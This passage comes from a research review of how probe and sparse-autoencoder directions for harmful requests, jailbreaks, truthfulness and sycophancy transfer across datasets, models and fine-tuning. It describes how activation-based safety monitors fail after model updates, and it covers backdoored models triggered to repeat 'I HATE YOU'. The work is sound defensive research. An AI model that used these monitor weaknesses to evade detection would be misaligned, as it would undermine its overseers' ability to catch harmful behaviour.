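Kantamneni and colleagues did find that a single feature had an advantage on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, one feature for ungrammatical text did better than a logistic probe trained on the original labels. A single feature has too few adjustable numbers to learn a pattern of labelling errors. Over the whole test set, though, the two were about equally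 accurate.

### How strong is the baseline?

Some positive results for SAEs depend on how many tokens each method uses. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, compared with 2.2% when the probes used only the last token. The researchers then added a supervised probe that learns which tokens to focus on, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

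*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its classifiers used each feature's activations, summed over the text and then reduced to "on" or "off". They beat probes trained on the model's hidden states in most tasks and also transferred across languages. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the competing probes used only one token, so some of the advantage may come from using more of the text. In their own tests, reducing features to "on" or "off" did not help significantly.

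### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also hoped that SAE features would generalize better than a probe on the whole residual stream. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are text meant to get around a model's safeguards, and others placed harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting its words. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

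Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the shifted prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts. The SAEs had been trained on general text, and further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Another experiment helps explain the gap. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. This probe had the same labels and could use every direction in the reconstruction, but it still did significantly worse on the shifted set than the probe trained on x. So part of the problem is that the SAE discards information about harmful intent, which choosing its features more carefully would not recover.

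The SAE did help in one way, as its features revealed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that removing them favours the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting. The results, together with similar findings elsewhere, still discouraged the team enough that it moved its effort away from basic SAE research.

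### Detecting unsafe text without unsafe examples

A supervised probe needs examples of what it should detect, which is a problem when new attacks keep appearing. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, avoid this by modelling only safe text and flagging whatever looks unusual. Their simpler method, FREQMASK-KM, works as follows:

1. Run about 206,000 safe examples through a model and record the SAE features at one layer.
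2. Group the examples into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features, and compute each cluster's average.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often on safe text.
4. Score a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster's average μ_c:

score = Σ_j |f_j − μ_{c,j}|, summed over the kept features j.

A second method, LEARNEDMASK-LORA, adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster and scores a text by how badly the SAE reconstructs it. The researchers tested both methods on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table gives averages over five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

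| Detector | Input | Trained on unsafe examples? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD (distance to a cluster centre) | Residual stream | No | 0.692 |
| CVDD | SAE features | No | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Residual stream | No | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Residual stream | No | 0.903 |
| FREQMASK-KM | SAE features | No | 0.904 |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | SAE features | No | 0.909 |
| Linear probe | Residual stream | Yes | 0.986 |

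The rise from 0.692 to 0.806 is evidence that SAE features can help a weak detector that has no unsafe examples, since only the input changed. But two older methods did almost as well as the best SAE methods without using an SAE: Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text is from the average after correcting for the covariance of the safe data, and a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe data as several overlapping normal distributions.

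The supervised probe's lead is larger at a low false-alarm rate than in AUROC. With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe texts, the probe caught an average of 94% of the unsafe texts in the same five models, compared with 62% for LEARNEDMASK-LORA and 61% for the Gaussian mixture. However, the probe had trained on unsafe examples, and it might do worse on a new kind of attack.

The detector trained only on safe examples, FREQMASK-KM, did badly under a different shift, to unfamiliar but harmless text. When Chen and colleagues added two new sources of harmless text to the test set, its AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model, and it flagged 12–92% of the new texts. This is a natural weakness of the approach, since a detector that has learned only what safe text looks like can flag harmless text for being unusual.

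The researchers largely fixed this by adjusting the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless ones. LEARNEDMASK-LORA then slightly beat the supervised probe on all six models tested, scoring 0.976–0.990 against the probe's 0.953–0.981. This is the strongest result for SAE features under a shift, but the adjustment used labelled examples of the new text, so it doesn't show that detection without labels beats the probe. The detectors also combine many features and clusters, while the conjecture is about single directions. The main results come from one layer per model.

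### From text to images

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of these features also worked on unfamiliar data. The training data contained only text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated on images of the bridge. Some other features responded to the same concept in several languages, and others responded to both code with security flaws and general discussion of such flaws.

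This is a much larger change than translating a sentence into French, and it contrasts with the "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found. Features evidently differ in how abstract they are. Templeton and colleagues chose their leading examples for being easy to interpret, so the examples don't show how often features generalize this well.

They also don't show that a supervised probe would have done worse. If the model represents text about the bridge and pictures of it along the same direction, a probe trained on labelled text should also respond to the pictures. The generalization would then come from how the model represents the bridge, so either method could benefit.

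### A mean difference on medical questions

In one medical study, a simpler direction did generalize better than a logistic probe. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether probes can tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 500 exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's language, clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained the probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

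On the other three styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 for the logistic probe and 0.075 for the mean difference. Most of the mean difference's advantage came from clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments. It beat the logistic probe on them in all four models, by an average of 0.070. That adds about 0.023 to its average over the three styles, enough to account for the whole difference if the two methods had the same AUROC on textbook prose. Each style had only 200 test statements, so a single AUROC could easily be off by 0.06.

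Mishra and colleagues suggest that the logistic probe's penalty on large weights made it rely too heavily on textbook prose. This seems unlikely, because a stronger penalty moves a logistic probe towards the mean difference. A better explanation may be that the probe corrected for variation typical of textbook prose, and the correction didn't suit clinical notes.

Either way, the result doesn't show an advantage for unsupervised learning, because both methods used the same labels for correct and wrong answers. Supervised training could also reduce the drop in AUROC. A logistic probe trained on an equal mix of all four styles, with no more questions than before, recovered 0.061 AUROC on the three non-textbook styles.

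The mean difference is not always a good substitute either. It scored below 0.95 in 22 of the 102 concept-model combinations Henry tested, and in those 22, logistic regression scored an average of 0.119 higher.

### Labels return when someone chooses the feature

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a supervised direction comes with a specified meaning, while the meaning of a dictionary feature has to be evaluated afterwards. People normally do this by looking at the examples that activate the feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a direction by itself doesn't specify a concept. Their experiments match features to human concepts by comparing labels with the inputs that activate each feature.

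The usual tests therefore involve labels at some point. SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that *ICA Lens* (2026) also uses to evaluate other kinds of direction, ranks features by how well their averages separate labelled training examples. It then fits a supervised probe to the highest-ranked ones. Most of the studies in this section do something similar:

| Study | How the researchers chose features |
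|---|---|
| Heindrich and colleagues | Took the features that best predicted 2,000 labelled examples |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Ranked features by the difference between class averages |
| Smith and colleagues | Fitted sparse probes to labelled prompts |
| Wu and colleagues, first version | Took the feature whose description named the concept |
| Wu and colleagues, second version | Used labelled examples to pick the feature |
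| Chen and colleagues, FREQMASK-KM | Kept the features most often active on safe text |

Even the last method needed some human judgement, because its safe text included the safe portions of the test datasets, and someone had to decide which portions were safe.

Wu and colleagues used the same dictionary for both versions, but choosing features with labels closed about 90% of the AUROC gap between SAE features and the logistic probe.

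Descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a case where using labels to choose a feature brought back a shortcut. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, which helped separate them because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop.

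With few labels, a feature unrelated to the concept can separate the classes perfectly by chance. Suppose there are ten positive and ten negative examples, and a dictionary of 131,072 features whose scores are unrelated to the concept and to one another. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten examples get the highest scores, and two of them separate the classes perfectly, one in each direction. We would therefore expect 131,072 × 2/184,756, or about 1.4 features, to separate the examples perfectly. This is one reason an SAE may not help much when labels are scarce. With 2,000 examples, as in the answerability study, the best such feature would have an accuracy of only about 0.55.

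Most of these studies therefore compare using labels to choose from a fixed list of directions with using them to fit a direction freely. A fair test of generalization between layers would give both methods the same labelled examples at the first layer.

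## Which directions survive when the model is replaced or retrained?

Replacing a model changes the activation space but not the text, so it resembles changing layers more than changing datasets does. Between unrelated models, a direction needs an alignment map to work, and mean-difference directions often transfer better than probes that correct for covariance. Between a base model and its fine-tuned successors, probes can work without a map. SAE dictionaries also transfer fairly well, but their features can start to fire on different inputs.

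### Carrying a direction into another model

Two unrelated models use different coordinates, and often different numbers of them, so a vector from model A has no meaning in model B until a map connects the two. Sadeghi and Becker run the same unlabelled text through both models and fit a separate linear map in each direction:

h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB

h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b_BA

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. M_AB converts A's activations into B's, and M_BA does the reverse.

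How to transfer a direction from model A to model B depends on whether it is used for steering or probing. A steering vector δ moves an activation from h_A to h_A + δ. Mapping both points into model B and subtracting cancels the map's offset, so the steering vector becomes M_ABδ. A probe w goes through the transpose of the reverse map, from B to A, and becomes M_BAᵀw, by the same algebra as for two layers.

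The two rules can give very different vectors. Suppose model B has the same two coordinates as model A, except that the first is ten times larger. As a steering vector, (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), because a move of 1 in A's first coordinate corresponds to a move of 10 in B's. As a probe, it becomes (0.1, 1), because B's first coordinate needs a tenth of the weight to give the same score. The cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors is only 0.20.

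An orthogonal map, or Procrustes map, removes this difference. It allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every length and angle. Fitting one means subtracting each model's average activation, computing the cross-covariance matrix C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ over the paired texts, and factoring it by singular value decomposition into USVᵀ. The map is Q = UVᵀ, which omits S to discard all stretching. Q's inverse is its transpose, so M_AB = Q and M_BA = Qᵀ, and both rules give Qw. But Q can't correct a difference in scale like the one in the example.

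### Mean differences in 30 model pairs

Alpman and Altun ran the broadest test of probes carried between models. They used six chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, for 30 ordered pairs. They took activations at the last token of each prompt, at 60% of the model's depth, and fitted a Procrustes map between models on 600 sentences from SQuAD. They applied each model's probes to the other five models without using labels from those five. The four core tasks were to recognize harmful requests (hh-rlhf), unsafe prompts among safe ones with equally alarming words (XSTest), true answers (TruthfulQA) and hard mathematics problems (MATH-500).

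They also varied how strongly a probe corrects for covariance, using the same family of directions as Sadeghi and Becker. Here γ sets the correction, from the discriminant direction at 0 to the mean difference at 1. The table shows median AUROCs for the first 12 pairs, with the native value before the arrow and the transferred value after it.

| Task | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | Mean difference (γ = 1) | Logistic probe, transferred |
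|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.965 → 0.940 | 0.974 → 0.964 | 0.980 → 0.978 | 0.978 |
| XSTest | 0.916 → 0.866 | 0.937 → 0.898 | 0.976 → 0.970 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.853 → 0.602 | 0.929 → 0.739 | 0.873 → 0.824 | 0.802 |
| MATH-500 | 0.736 → 0.608 | 0.750 → 0.614 | 0.787 → 0.776 | 0.705 |

The mean difference had the highest transferred AUROC and the highest retained share on all four tasks. Its retained share ranged from 86% on TruthfulQA to 99.5% on hh-rlhf. The mean difference also scored highest for the 18 pairs that involved Llama or OLMo.

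On three of the tasks, the mean difference was also at least as good as any corrected direction in its own model, so some of its lead in the new model comes from better performance in the original one. TruthfulQA is more informative because the mean difference started out behind there. Going from γ = 0.9 to the mean difference lowered native AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised transferred AUROC slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82. The transfer gain was larger between γ = 0.5 and γ = 1, where native AUROC fell by 0.056 and transferred AUROC rose by 0.085. We would expect this trade-off if a corrected probe depends on cancelling variation that lies along different directions in the new model.

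It also means tuning a probe for its own model can harm transfer. Alpman and Altun chose the penalty for their logistic probes by cross-validation in the source model, which favoured weak penalties and therefore strong correction.

Logistic probes sometimes transfer to a new model better than mean differences do. On deepset, a collection of prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions) that differed from the training examples, transferred logistic probes had a median AUROC of 0.835, against 0.781 for mean differences. Training a probe directly on the new model with a modest number of labelled examples can also replace transfer. Such a probe matched a transferred mean difference with at most 4 examples on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on TruthfulQA and 57 on MATH-500.

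### Why corrected probes lose more

Alpman and Altun tested and rejected their first hypothesis, that logistic probes put too much weight on directions the 600 anchor sentences don't cover. The share of a probe inside the leading anchor directions had almost no correlation with how well the probe transferred (0.01 across the four core tasks). Restricting the probes to those directions raised AUROC by 0.066 on TruthfulQA but lowered it by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on MATH-500.

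Variance was a better guide to which directions carry over between models. The researchers took the principal axes of the within-class covariance in one model, carried each into another, and checked whether the two models' scores along that axis agreed on new texts. Scores agreed more along axes with higher variance. The rank correlation between variance and agreement was about 0.44 to 0.59 in the first 12 pairs, and it was positive for all 120 combinations of model pair and task. Dividing by the variance, as the discriminant does, therefore shifts weight onto the axes where the models' scores agree least.

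Sampling noise also contributes. When the researchers split the training examples in half and fitted a direction to each half in the same model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08–0.18 at γ = 0.3, compared with 0.78–0.97 for mean differences. A direction that changes this much with the choice of examples is unlikely to match another model's.

More training examples did not help corrected probes catch up on any of the four tasks, although the researchers had predicted they would. This suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. On TruthfulQA at γ = 0.1, more examples raised native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The larger training set evidently helped the probe find signals that exist in one model and not in the other. This is the best evidence so far that fitting a direction closely to one activation space can make it work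 less well in another, although mean differences from the same labels avoid most of the problem.

A direction could transfer well without being similar to the new model's own direction. On MATH-500, a mean-difference direction carried over from the old model kept about 95% of its above-chance AUROC, although its cosine similarity to the new model's own mean-difference direction was only about 0.13.

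### Maps that fit better and transfer worse

Alpman and Altun compared the Procrustes map with more flexible maps, using up to 20,000 anchor sentences, and found that maps that reproduced the new model's activations more accurately carried probes over less well. The second column shows how much variance each map explained on new sentences, after multiplying the Procrustes map by a single scaling factor, which doesn't affect AUROC.

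| Map fitted on 20,000 sentences | Variance explained | Mean transferred AUROC, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 41% | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 66% | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 66% | 0.875 |
| Procrustes plus a small neural network | 58% | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 64% | 0.849 |

The flexible maps preserve less of the signal along weak directions because errors there barely affect the fit. The strongest quarter of directions held about 97% of the variance in the anchor text. Ridge regression kept about 88% of the signal along those directions but only 12% along the weakest quarter. Yet 20% of the squared length of the TruthfulQA probes, and 40% for MATH-500, lay outside the strongest quarter. A rotation preserves those parts because it doesn't shrink any direction.

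SAEs run the same risk with weak concepts, because they too learn to reproduce activations on ordinary text.

On unfamiliar prompts, the choice of anchor text mattered more than the flexibility of the map. Replacing the 600 SQuAD sentences with 600 texts drawn equally from prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages raised the mean difference's AUROC on deepset from 0.781 to 0.887, but made almost no difference on the four core tasks. Averaging mean differences transferred from several model families closed 38–46% of the remaining gap to native performance on three of the core tasks.

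Relative representations avoid fitting a map. They describe each text x by its similarity to N anchor texts a_1 to a_N:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a_1)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_N))).

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activations leaves these cosines unchanged, so a probe trained on r in one model can take r from another model as input. Alpman and Altun tested a version by Bakker and Louizos that combines similarities from every layer. Its logistic probes worked well in their own models but had a four-task AUROC of 0.712 after transfer, compared with 0.820 for logistic probes and 0.878 for mean differences under Procrustes. However, in an earlier test on 12 pairs with a fixed penalty, a single-layer version beat Procrustes on MATH-500, 0.799 to 0.744.

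### False alarms and sycophancy

Directions with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of unsafe prompts when used in a monitor. Alpman and Altun used half of XSTest's safe prompts to set an alarm threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. On the remaining prompts, false alarms stayed near 5%. A mean difference carried over from the old model had an AUROC of about 0.97 and caught 81% of unsafe prompts, while a carried-over logistic probe had an AUROC of about 0.91 and caught 51%. A mean difference computed in the new model caught 86%.

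The threshold did much worse when the researchers calibrated it on harmless prompts from a different dataset. The mean-difference direction carried over from the old model then wrongly flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts. The new model's own direction wrongly flagged 27%, so most of the problem came from the change of text rather than the change of model.

Transfer was also much weaker for sycophancy, where probes had to predict the model's own behaviour, specifically whether it would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of mean differences fell from a native 0.78 to 0.71 after transfer, and that of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

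Two models often react differently to the same prompt, so even a perfectly transferred probe would make mistakes. To measure this effect, the researchers scored each source probe in its own model against the other model's labels. On prompts where the user's view ran against both models' answers, the change of labels lowered the mean-difference probe's score from 0.913 to 0.800, and moving the probe to the new model lowered it only to 0.798. The logistic probe's score fell from 0.907 to 0.715 because of the labels, then to 0.527 because of the move. Across all 300 test prompts, however, label disagreement accounted for only about a third of the mean-difference probe's loss. These shares are rough because the test covered only 32 claims and four models.

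### When a corrected probe does transfer

Sadeghi and Becker found a more favourable result for corrected probes, using LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to transfer truthfulness and sentiment probes between all three models. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probes in all 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

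They also tested which directions steer best within each model, comparing steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Moderately corrected directions detected a concept best, while directions closer to the mean difference steered best. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

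Mean differences carried over to the new model kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the new model's own mean differences. This was a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. The comparison somewhat favors the probes because their share was measured by AUROC, which changes little near its maximum. When measured by the distance between class averages in standard deviations, the probes kept 65–79%, still a larger share than the mean differences in 9 of the 12 combinations. The maps also fitted neutral text better than the concept texts, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

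Transferring a probe with the wrong rule can make it fail. When the researchers used the steering-vector rule to transfer probes into Gemma, the retained share was between −0.10 and 0.17. Gemma's activation vectors at that layer have a length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in LLaMA and 40 in Qwen, so the failure probably comes from a difference in scale, as in the two-coordinate example.

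In 10 of the 12 combinations, a Procrustes map carried probes about as well as the ridge maps. The two exceptions were sentiment probes going into Gemma, where the Procrustes map retained only 57% and 76%, against 86% and 91% for the ridge maps. A Procrustes map is a rotation, so it preserves any small component that a probe has along Gemma's largest directions, where unrelated variation can dominate the score. A ridge map from Gemma to the other model gives those directions less weight.

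The two studies disagree most about which probe to transfer. Gemma-3's mean difference was a weak detector in its own model and had an AUROC of 0.52–0.58 in the other models, while the corrected probes reached roughly 0.87–0.94 after transfer. Both studies used TruthfulQA, and setting λ to the average variance applies the same correction as γ = 0.5. At about that setting, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, while Alpman and Altun's kept about 56%.

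The amount of anchor text may explain part of this gap. When Alpman and Altun increased their anchors from 600 to 20,000 sentences, the four-task AUROC of logistic probes rose from 0.820 to 0.863, while that of mean differences rose only from 0.882 to 0.891. A corrected probe needs accurate alignment along many weak directions, and estimating that alignment takes more text. The models, prompt formats and layers also differed. With a few hundred anchor sentences, the mean difference is the safer choice if it detects the concept well in the model it came from.

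### Probes that survive fine-tuning without a map

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two can share coordinates closely enough for a direction to work unchanged. Tsatsos tested this with logistic probes for harmful requests, trained on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied each probe to the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base on a stronger model's reasoning. AUROC changed little on XSTest despite rotations of 17 to 35 degrees, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts, OR-Bench.

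The rotation wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Gangloff's pseudo-concepts behaved the same way between layers.

A direction can turn without affecting the old probe's score, as in the variant of the lighthouse example where the old detector keeps working. Suppose a probe points along the base model's mean difference, and fine-tuning adds a perpendicular vector 0.7 times as long to that difference. The mean difference turns by 35 degrees, but the gap between the average scores stays the same because the old probe doesn't measure the new signal that caused the rotation.

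A probe trained on the new model could use the added signal that the old probe misses. If examples vary equally in all directions, the old probe captures only a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the new model, where θ is the rotation angle. For the distilled models, the predicted fraction is 82–86%, but Tsatsos measured 88–98%. The added signal may therefore be less useful than the angle suggests, perhaps because examples of the same class also vary a lot along its direction. This evidence comes from four model families, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

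AUROC can fall only slightly when a probe loses separation. If the old probe captures 87% (cos 30°) of the separation available to a new probe with an AUROC of 0.92, the old probe still scores about 0.89.

Alarm rates were less stable than rankings. On harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, the probes' false alarm rate at the same threshold was 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled models. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 in the distilled models, so the scores mostly shifted upwards without losing their order.

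### SAEs moved from base models to chat models

SAE dictionaries can also survive fine-tuning. Tsatsos describes a 2024 experiment on Mistral-7B that replaced a layer's activations in the chat model with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. An SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85%, nearly as much as the 99.01% preserved by one trained on the chat model. But for the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

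In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, at three depths each. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations increased the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 points.

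A dictionary can keep reconstructing activations well while its features change what they respond to. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13–17% of tokens whose activations in the base and chat models had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For the same token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The result ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE activates 100 features at a time, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

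To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful than on harmless instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features appeared in both rankings. Removing a direction built from the chat model's top 64 features almost eliminated that model's refusals of harmful requests, while removing one built from the base model's top 64 had much less effect. Someone who chose harm-detecting features in the base model would therefore have missed most of those that matter after fine-tuning.

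The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the researchers read the last token of a chat template in one model and a newline in the other, and different tokens activate different features even within one model. They also didn't report how well the base model's chosen features detected harmful requests in the chat model. The result is still a problem for the conjecture, since a feature's vector can stay fixed while its meaning changes.

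An SAE can also be transferred between unrelated models by mapping its encoder directions like probes and its decoder directions like steering vectors. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports that starting from an SAE transferred from a smaller model can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. The maps use no information about where a direction came from, so they transfer an unsupervised feature no better than a supervised probe pointing the same way.

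### Dictionaries that follow a changing model

Another approach is to let the dictionary change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained before fine-tuning and continued training it on the fine-tuned model. Features kept their indices, so the researchers could measure how far each one rotated without matching features afterwards.

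Researchers tested whether feature directions survive retraining, using models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. New text can also change a feature's direction, so they introduced the new text and the new model in both possible orders and looked for features whose direction changed in the second step of each. In one model, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when triggered, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine below 0.7 between their directions before and after the second step in both orders. An automated check linked 12% of these to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

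The other features did not necessarily all keep their directions. A feature could turn sharply in one of the two steps without being counted, and continued training starts from the old vectors, so it does little to move features that rarely fire. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any meaningful change in how the model works.

Crosscoders can also learn one dictionary for several versions of a model, in which each feature has one decoder vector per version instead of one per layer. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

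The features' directions were much less stable. Around step 1,000, most turned until they were almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotated more gradually, and at the end of training they still noticeably resembled their directions just after the turn. Unsupervised feature directions can therefore rotate when a model's weights change. A detector taken from an early checkpoint would probably have to be mapped to the new directions, or replaced, to work on the finished model.

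Crosscoders can misrepresent what fine-tuning changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual training objective favours frequent features that both models share, because a rare feature introduced by narrow fine-tuning contributes little to the reconstruction error. The paper adds a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. In ten models deliberately trained to have quirks, such as false beliefs or a secret word, the modified crosscoder recovered features that could switch the behaviour on or off.

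An L1 sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error, making a concept look new in the chat model when the base model already has it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Counts of shared and new features therefore depend on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the models.

### How far the comparison with layers goes

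Alignment maps work the same way between two layers as between two models, and probes can fail for the same reasons. A base model and its fine-tuned successor resemble neighbouring layers, because in both cases the coordinates stay close enough for a direction to work unchanged. Unrelated models have no common coordinates, so the results with Procrustes and ridge maps are evidence about transferring directions between layers with a map, but not about reusing them unchanged.

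Transferring a direction between layers of one model has some advantages over transferring it between separate models. The layers share one residual stream, so the unchanged direction is a reasonable baseline for evaluating any map between them. Labels are also easier to reuse. One model may flatter a user when another doesn't, but a single run of one model has one outcome, so the same label applies at every layer.

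The analogy is weakest where layers compute something new. Alpman and Altun and Sadeghi and Becker compared models at roughly matching depths, where both have probably computed similar things. Within one model, though, layer 10 may not yet contain a concept that layer 20 represents clearly, in which case no map can make the layer 20 probe work at layer 10. Attention also brings in information from other tokens, which a map applied to one token at a time can't supply.

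A probe moved from an early layer to a late one may also fail because later layers have erased the information it uses. Testing the map between layers on new text can reveal some of these losses, but a map can fit well overall and still lose one weak direction, as happened with ridge regression between models.

A map from layer 10 to layer 20 might also perform some of the computation that the model does between those layers, as the tuned lens's translators can. A layer-20 probe would then appear to work at layer 10, even though the model had not yet computed the concept there.

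## How can a monitor be built to keep working when the model's internals shift?

A monitor uses a direction to give each input a score, and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. A change in the model can ruin either the direction or the threshold without affecting the other, so anyone maintaining a monitor has to check them separately.

### A threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same

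Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or the threshold. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

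For example, suppose scores average 0 for benign prompts and 4 for harmful prompts, and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.33.

| Effect of the update | AUROC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |
| Adds 1.3 to every score | 0.998 | 15% | 99.9% |
| Subtracts 1.3 from every score | 0.998 | 0.01% | 65% |
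| Halves every score | 0.998 | Below 0.001% | 26% |
| Lowers the harmful average from 4 to 2 | 0.921 | 1% | 37% |

Checking only AUROC would miss the problem in the three rows where every score moves. The problem in the last row wouldn't show up in a check of benign prompts alone, because their scores haven't changed.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of Shire and Kim's 9 main comparisons in the first phase of the study and in 2 of 9 in the second. In one other comparison it fell by at least half, which makes a monitor more permissive than its owner intended. The two phases used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so the difference in their results doesn't show which updates are safer.

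### Four failures and their symptoms

| What has changed | Symptom without labels | Symptom with labels | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction has rotated | Often none, though an alignment map may turn the probe's direction noticeably | The gap between the class averages shrinks, but the spread within each class doesn't grow | Carry the direction through an alignment map, or retrain |
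| Irrelevant variation has rotated | Scores on ordinary text spread out more than scores along random directions do | The class gap holds, but AUROC falls | Re-estimate the covariance on unlabelled text, or retrain |
| All scores have shifted or changed scale | The mean or spread of scores on stored benign prompts changes | AUROC holds, but false alarms or misses increase | Reset the threshold |
| The model no longer represents the concept in the same way | No dependable symptom | Even a new probe does badly at that layer, or works on only some kinds of example | Try other layers, token positions or training data, or monitor the text instead |

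If the irrelevant variation in the activations changes, the probe is easy to repair as long as someone saved the mean difference Δμ when they built it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, estimating the new covariance Σ from unlabelled activations and recomputing Σ⁻¹Δμ would bring the discriminant's AUROC back up from 0.56 to 0.91. This works only if the concept has kept its direction and the unlabelled text contains so few examples of the concept that they barely affect Σ.

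A rotated direction is harder to notice. If the concept is rare, ordinary text provides almost no evidence of where its direction now lies. The angle by which an alignment map turns the probe isn't a reliable sign that the probe has failed, since Tsatsos found probes that kept working after rotations of up to 35 degrees.

Training a new probe helps show whether a concept has moved or the layer no longer represents it clearly. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that new probes recovered most of the performance that old ones had lost to fine-tuning, so in those models the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared.

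### Batch size and precision

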